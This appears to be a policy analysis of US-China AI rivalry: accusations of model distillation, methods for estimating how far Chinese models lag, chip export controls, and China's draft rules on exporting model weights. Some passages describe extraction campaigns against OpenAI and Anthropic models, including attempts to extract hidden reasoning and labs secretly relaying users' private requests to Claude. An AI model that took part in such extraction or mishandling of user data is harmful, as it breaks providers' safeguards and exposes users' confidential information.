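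OpenAI's most detailed accusation concerns Moonshot. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but it isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group.

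OpenAI did not say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot or how many requests succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Business Today suggested that the outputs might have helped train Kimi K3, but Moonshot launched K3 about a week before the activity peaked. The July activity could have contributed much more to K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

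In July, Kratsios separately accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model. CyberScoop reported that he did not explain how the government knew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same month that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also distilled his company's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

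The September advisory repeated the charge about Fable. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's launch, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's post-training. Anthropic's September report also gives the charge little support. According to the report, Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up.

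### The replies, and how much distillation explains

Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. The day after the agencies published their advisory, China's commerce ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The ministry is right about the technique in general, but it did not address the alleged false accounts.

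DeepSeek answered the charge about R1 when it published the work in Nature in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model, V3, had absorbed AI-written text already on the web. This accidental distillation affects almost every lab, so a Chinese model calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said he could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other groups had reproduced the method well enough to suggest that DeepSeek did not need them.

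A lab could measure how much distillation helps by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with the teacher model's outputs and one without, and comparing their scores. Only the Chinese labs have the base models and the data to do this for their own flagships, and none has published such a comparison. Anthropic says its own experiments produced "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gave no scores.

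Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, is a poor sign of distillation. K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of such work, which would explain why K3 did worse there than on general tests. But Anthropic reports that distilled models can gain dangerous hacking skills even when the collected answers contain little about hacking. Moonshot may simply have done less training on hacking.

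Recent delays are better evidence that distillation saves the labs time. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards had slowed the company's development and that it had turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data, The Business Times reported. Another source partly blamed the safeguards for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If these anonymous accounts are right, Moonshot's denial is at least incomplete, and the labs cannot easily make up the time that distillation saves them.

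That still falls short of the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy. Architecture and distillation can both matter, because architecture gets more out of each operation and distillation provides material for post-training. Just Security's judgement that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" fits the evidence better.

### Tighter access and proposed penalties

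American companies have made it harder to collect their models' answers. Anthropic now requires some customers to prove their identity and bans accounts it links to distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also strengthened protection of their models' hidden reasoning. The agencies advised going further by quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. SecureWorld warned that legitimate heavy users might then wonder whether they were getting worse answers too.

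Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan, announced in April, would worry Chinese labs. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bipartisan bill to identify foreign groups that extract the abilities of closed American models and punish them, including with sanctions. The State Department meanwhile issued a global warning about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The White House had raised the issue shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, and the issue could complicate the trip, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

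Adding more labs to the Entity List would probably have little effect on distillation. According to Anthropic and the agencies, Z.ai was distilling American models in mid-2026, when it was already on the list. Listing Alibaba would not stop Airbnb from running Qwen. Financial sanctions would be more disruptive, because American firms might fear that using a sanctioned company's model counted as dealing with the company.

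### What the charge means for users

Distillation does not by itself make a model unsafe, and it gives the Chinese state no access to users' data. Anthropic argues that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its outputs. This is plausible because a lab collecting useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals. CAISI's tests found that Chinese models refuse less, but weaker safety training by the labs could also explain this.

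Anthropic said in the February disclosure that DeepSeek had asked Claude for answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. If so, DeepSeek was deliberately producing training data for censored answers.

For customers, Anthropic's most serious claim is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi allegedly also copied its users' conversations to Claude, but did not show them Claude's replies. The forwarded material included names, company data and passwords. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks probably had links to the PLA, submitted surveillance records from cameras in Chengdu, some of which were outside military sites.

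If that account is accurate, Chinese security data ended up with an American company, which the authorities in Beijing are very unlikely to have approved. They may have known about distillation in general without knowing how the labs did it.

A European insurer using Moonshot's API could not have known whether its customers' medical notes had gone to China, the United States or both. Anyone who tested the models through those services may also have unknowingly evaluated Claude instead. Neither problem arises with downloaded weights, which CAISI used for its assessment of GLM-5.2.

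## Whether the controls have held Chinese labs back

Washington wants the chip controls to slow Chinese AI. Most testers' estimates for 2026 put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones, but it is much harder to tell how much of that lag the controls caused.

### How testers compute a lag

The simplest method needs only two dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

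gap = D − T

where D is the day a model came out and T is the earliest day on which a closed model had reached the same score. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag of this kind tells us how long ago American labs were at the same level, but it does not predict how long a Chinese lab will need to reach the current one.

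CAISI, the American testing body, uses a method from school examinations called item response theory, which can combine tests of very different difficulty. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The chance that model i solves task j depends on the model's ability θᵢ and the task's difficulty δⱼ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

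In its May 2026 assessment, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

V4's single score combines uneven results. The model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 44% against 78% on PortBench, a test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and a suite with more mathematics and fewer puzzles would have produced a shorter lag.

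The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant. It also suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda. But DeepSeek's own paper acknowledged that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates therefore differed by two to five months.

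### Why the estimates differ

Three groups of testers estimated how far GLM-5.2 lags American models, with results from just over three months to almost seven, depending on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | American model at the same level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
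| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older at every level of difficulty. It did worse in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

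Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the same weakness in open models generally. He wrote in *Import AI 465* that they can look strong on short tests but generalise less well, and that he suspected Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but AISI's results are consistent with his view.

AISI also found that the lag in hacking had shrunk to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In a July test on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best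 American models did so in six and seven.

On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 was still clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which was only a month older and had reached step 11. The institutes gave no estimate of K3's lag in months, and their overall hacking score for K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

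Epoch AI's estimates of the lag also vary with what it compares. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by about four months between January and May 2026. The October update in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Open models were also about seven months behind on a visual test that asks about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

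Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. If K2.6 had scored 150.0, GPT-5 from August 2025 would have matched it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both scores.

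Estimates also differ depending on whether developers could have trained on the test questions. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the private benchmark WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would turn a four-month lag into nearly the eight months that CAISI estimated. The team also warned that private tests can exaggerate the gap, since testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may serve them badly. This applies less to CAISI, which ran V4 on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results as a check.

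Comparisons of raw scores are the least reliable. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3%, "the lowest on record". In late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026). These figures do not show that the gap grew from 3% to 28% in seven weeks, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and both sides had released new models. Tom's Hardware also suggested that the lag could reach nine months, but it did not explain the estimate. On some measures there has been no lag. K3 went straight to the top of the coding leaderboard run by the comparison site Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

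### Why a lag cannot show that the controls work

The lag between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much the controls have slowed Chinese labs, because nobody can observe the models those labs would have built without the controls. A seven-month lag would mean the controls set them back five months if they would have trailed by two months with free access to Nvidia's chips, and not at all if they would have trailed by seven months anyway. Epoch AI's seven-month average also doesn't allow a clean before-and-after comparison, because it starts in 2023 and the first rule dates from October 2022.

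Money is another possible cause. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho. Zhipu could not have matched that spending even without export controls. Its revenue that year was $105 million, while 10,000 H100s would have cost $300 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

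Talent could widen or narrow the lag, and a very good team can hide the effect of a chip shortage. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and he notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation for its results, since the company has worked on its GLM models longer than almost any other lab has worked on its own models.

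Distillation, smuggling, rented chips and stockpiles also make the controls look weaker than they would be if Washington enforced them fully. Ho thinks distillation, which means training on stronger models' outputs, may reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, though he calls the evidence patchy. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an American open model whose makers used distillation among other methods. It beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens.

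Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how much Chinese labs get out of small runs.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
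| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on about an eleventh of the compute. It beat Grok 4 on about a ninetieth. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are several times too high, the American runs were much larger. These figures could mean that a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back and good engineering makes up most of the difference. They could also mean that the largest American runs were wasteful, as Ho suspects xAI's were.

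### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

People who think the controls have failed often cite DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported that the final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

The arithmetic holds up. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb for pretraining

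6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To finish the run in the time DeepSeek reported, each chip would have had to perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% of its peak speed, and the H800 calculates just as fast, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to finish in that time.

The $5.6 million covers only that run. DeepSeek says in its paper that this excludes earlier research and trial runs, which is a large omission. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on their final runs. DeepSeek also calculated the figure as if it had rented the chips. Buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, not including servers, cables, electricity or salaries. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total.

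DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so V3 is a poor test of today's rules. It does show how few chips a strong model needed in 2024. Even 757 H100s, just under the licence threshold in the November 2026 rule, could have finished V3's training run in about five months, though models have grown since then.

### What Chinese companies say about chips

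For years, Chinese executives have described chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a Chinese interview in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. He has since also warned investors of a shortage of chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying early in 2026 that the gap with American AI might be "actually widening", which an executive trying to impress investors would have little reason to say.

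Alibaba has given the most specific account of how a shortage affects a lab. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen's development, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to researching its next models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Two months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had told investors that the company could not install servers fast enough to meet customers' orders.

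In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company had enough advanced chips in stock to train several more generations of models. In November Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips.

Tencent's underspending is stronger evidence of the controls' effect than Zhipu's complaint, because Tencent had the money for more chips and could not spend it, while Zhipu might have been unable to pay for them. Alibaba's shortage is harder to attribute to the controls, because American cloud companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia, including Microsoft, were also telling investors that they could not meet demand. The Chinese government's reluctance to approve imports added to the shortage in 2026.

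Chinese labs have most clearly run short of chips when trying to serve users. Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions within three days of launching K3. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek admitted when it released V4 Pro that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers. By December DeepSeek was serving large numbers of customers on Huawei chips, though with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash.

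### The delays of November 2026

The most recent evidence is a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size. According to The Business Times, unnamed sources told Reuters that Z.ai still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that the American rule on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

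Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A source said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that chips available in China could not make up the difference. By that estimate, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might in that case not arrive until about the middle of 2027.

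These forecasts rely on anonymous sources, and most of what they describe has not happened yet. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it cannot have caused much of Z.ai's earlier delay, which one source blamed partly on American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's longer interval also depends on the company losing all its overseas chips, and BIS may license some of them.

Which models are delayed will help to separate the two causes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation affect post-training and the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on rented chips affect the large pretraining runs that flagships need. Much recent Chinese progress has come from post-training. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," Z.ai wrote in August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If GLM and Kimi continue to get regular updates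 in 2027 but the flagships GLM-5.5 and K4 are delayed, the chip rule will be the more likely explanation.

### Delayed effects and leaks

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls already work and have helped create an American lead of about seven months. He expects the lead to grow to years if Washington closes the gaps in the controls. He says smuggled chips, distillation and Chinese access to other American technology have kept the lead from being larger. American officials have said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and McGuire noticed that DeepSeek's V4 paper does not mention its training chips, although the V3 paper did.

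The controls take effect with a delay because Chinese labs can use stockpiled chips until newer ones outperform them by too much. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin has about 25 times the peak inference speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and about five times the memory speed. Ho thinks the gap in computing power may widen over the next two to three years, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips each. American companies can also make more use of the best models to speed up their own research.

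Almost any result seems to fit McGuire's argument, since he can take a long lag as evidence that the controls work and a short one as evidence that they leak. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Washington still restricted most advanced chips. McGuire can answer that Chinese labs were renting chips abroad and distilling American models more heavily in that period. The November rule and the new safeguards should weaken both explanations. If Chinese labs still trail by only four to eight months at the end of 2027, and no large new leaks have come to light, his case will be much weaker.

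Ho guesses that the compute gap has not changed much and that this is why the capability gap has stayed steady. If he is right, chips are important, but that does not show how much of the compute gap comes from the controls and how much from American companies having more money to spend.

### Pressure to become efficient and self-sufficient

Others, most prominently Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push Chinese companies to use limited computing power more efficiently and to build their own chips. Experts made a milder case to AFP, saying that the latest curbs limit access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own semiconductor industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Chan expects the gap to widen at first and Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

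The efficiency half of the argument has good examples. DeepSeek developed ways to shrink the memory a model needs during a conversation and to make reinforcement learning more efficient. V4 can handle a million tokens of text at a fraction of V3's cost. Ho accepts that scarcity encourages labs to gamble on ideas that save compute, but points out that American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too, and that testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of chips. If both sides adopt the same method, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. McGuire agrees that Chinese labs are largely keeping pace on efficiency, but if the argument were right, pressure from the controls should have put them ahead.

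The argument that the controls encourage Chinese self-sufficiency is stronger over a longer period. DeepSeek has moved much of its work to Huawei's chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs. Neither would have had much reason to do this if Nvidia's chips had stayed easy to get. Epoch AI replies that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them. The chip controls therefore create demand for Huawei's products, while the equipment controls limit how many Huawei can make.

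Chan suggests judging the controls' effect by how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. No leading model has publicly met that test. Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened without the controls.

### How many users a country can serve

Lennart Heim, then at the American research organisation RAND, argued in 2025 that China would keep producing competitive models and that America's real advantage lay in its total computing power. A training run needs a fixed number of chips for a few weeks or months. The illustrative run for a model like M4 would take about 10,000 H100s for five weeks, which is less than 0.4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have. Controls are unlikely to stop a determined lab from gathering 10,000 chips. But the computation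 needed to serve users grows with their number.

Suppose each office worker's AI agent processes ten million tokens a day. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 54 minutes to do this with a model like M4. Agents for 100 million workers would need about 3.8 million H100s running day and night, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Real systems reuse earlier calculations and run into memory limits, so this figure could be several times too high or too low. Even so, a country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many agents of the same quality.

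Michael Horowitz, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that having the best model is not what matters most, but worries that China could do well in spreading its technology. He thinks economic and military power will come from adopting good-enough AI quickly and widely, and that V4 is well suited to this because it is open and costs at most a quarter as much as its American competitors. McGuire replies that the low price is irrelevant if DeepSeek cannot serve the model to many customers.

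However, other companies can also run the weights. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on outside hosts, so DeepSeek's shortage did not hinder the test. AISI estimated that one run of its long simulated attack would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's list prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. Chip controls on China do little to limit the use of Chinese open models in Europe or America, where hosts can buy Nvidia's chips freely. The controls do limit use inside China and the income that Chinese labs earn from their own services.

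Heim's distinction between training and use is also less clear for a single lab than for a country. China's chips belong to many owners, and a start-up that needs 10,000 in one place cannot borrow Alibaba's. Lin complained that Qwen's customers were using the chips his researchers needed. A lab that turns customers away to protect its research loses revenue that could pay for the next model, and Moonshot faced that choice when it stopped selling subscriptions to K3.

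## Beijing's policy on releasing model weights

The Chinese government has mostly encouraged developers to release their model weights. Developers have several reasons to do so, including that a lab short of chips can rely on other companies to run its models for users. Since October 2026, however, exporters have had to register transfers of certain AI technologies, and the government has proposed requiring a licence to export the largest and best models.

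### Why labs give models away

Releasing model weights won Chinese labs foreign users who would not otherwise have trusted them. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that labs trailing the Americans gained trust by publishing their weights and architectures, and gave up revenue to do so. For example, a European insurer that would not send its claims data to a lab in Hangzhou can run the same model in Frankfurt. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more a cultural act than a business one and said that secrecy gives a company only a short-lived advantage.

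Outsiders also do free engineering work on published models. They adapt them to new languages and hardware, find faults and build products that show what the models can do, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. The lab gets little of this work back directly, because companies often keep their improved versions private. It benefits mainly because many developers learn to use its models and may later pay for its services.

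The chip shortage explains part of the pattern. Moonshot turned away subscribers days after launching K3, and DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers. Both published the weights, so hosts with plenty of Nvidia chips could serve the users that the two companies could not. But when the companies described these limits on their services, they did not give them as reasons for publishing.

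Alibaba and Z.ai do not fit this explanation well. Alibaba said in late 2025 that it could not install servers fast enough to meet orders, yet it kept Qwen4-Max closed a year later. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a 300-billion-parameter model, even though it says it serves the model entirely on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Those chips handled 62 trillion tokens while Z.ai tested the model anonymously on two foreign platforms. Z.ai's claim about the chips is unverified and concerns a fairly small model, but if it is true, the company has less need for others to run the model on their own hardware.

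Some labs also want a share of what hosts earn. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement. According to 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), leaked notes on Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, describe cloud companies negotiating a revenue split with Z.ai before the launch. 快科技 could not fully confirm the notes. The shortage therefore better explains why labs welcome other hosts than why they publish weights at all.

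### Openness and control in official policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed "open source and openness" in its 2017 plan for AI, before large language models existed. In August 2025 its "AI Plus" policy called for open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to give students academic credit for contributing to them.

Xi Jinping repeated the phrase on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Some observers concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of open weights, but Webster concluded that it had not yet decided how to balance development and security. Xi set out four views on AI. The first was about openness, but the second called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also commit the state to giving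 development and security equal weight.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open models. Running the most capable ones can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, Chinese platforms verify their users' identities, and the models carry some political limits in their weights. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might find open models too dangerous to release once their hacking and biological risks approached those of Anthropic's Mythos.

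Officials had already begun preparing new rules in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading AI companies, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster. Xi therefore praised openness while his ministries were drafting limits on it, which supports Webster's view that control was as much a part of the policy as openness.

### Announcement 48

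On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 商务部) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires a licence. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

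*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, describes technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include models that companies train on China's "core data", the category that Chinese law protects most strictly, and then offer as services. The restricted technologies include some chip designs, as well as AI that finds software flaws if it meets certain benchmarks.

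A company would also need a licence to export the core technologies of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technologies include the weights, the source code, the architecture and methods for making training and inference more efficient.

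**Training compute.** President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk reported that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October, and that the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the threshold, so it mostly concerns future models.

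In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4 have since passed that size. The parameter test suits Chinese labs, whose mixture-of-experts models are very large but need comparatively little compute to train. A lab could avoid the test by designing a model just under the limit.

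The rank test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, among other things, but the draft does not name the rankings that count. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. GLM-5.3-Flash has far fewer than two trillion parameters, but it might qualify because it topped usage charts during its anonymous trial.

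MOFCOM's proposed export controls would not restrict most ways of using a Chinese model. Foreign customers could still reach a restricted model through an API, app or website, and could run lightweight versions on their own devices, according to the ministry's answers to reporters in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, because the technology would leave China. A lab that used its own cloud abroad or published a model as open source could get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says would be approved almost as soon as the lab filed. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public.

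The duty to register took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of it. MOFCOM can add other cases. Exporters judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, and must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

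Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that registering is not the same as getting a licence. But ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and thinks Beijing is gathering data to decide what to license. The form covers exports that involve no contract, and ChinaTalk suggests this part may be aimed at open-source releases.

The comment period ended on 15 November. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), from the Korean law firm Yulchon, still described the final scope as undecided. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also treated the document as a proposal. Companies therefore have to register now, but they cannot yet rely on the automatic licences that MOFCOM has promised.

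### The rules applied to GLM-5.5

Z.ai's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about three trillion parameters, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*. That is well over the two-trillion limit, so Z.ai would need a licence to export the weights under the draft. The model would probably not meet the compute test. If it activated 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, and trained on an illustrative 30 trillion tokens, pretraining would take

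6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is less than a fifth of the threshold. One test is enough, however, and the treatment would then depend on how the model reached its users.

| How GLM-5.5 reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft | Who receives the user's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai's app or API | No licence | Z.ai |
| Z.ai's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Z.ai |
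| Z.ai gives the weights privately to a foreign cloud company | Licence, with no general promise of automatic approval | The cloud company |
| Z.ai publishes the weights | Automatic licence promised | Whoever runs the model |
| Someone copies weights that Z.ai has already published | No licence | Whoever runs the model |

Publishing the weights would therefore be easier for Z.ai than licensing them privately to one foreign partner. Beijing could refuse or delay the first publication but would not control the copies that followed.

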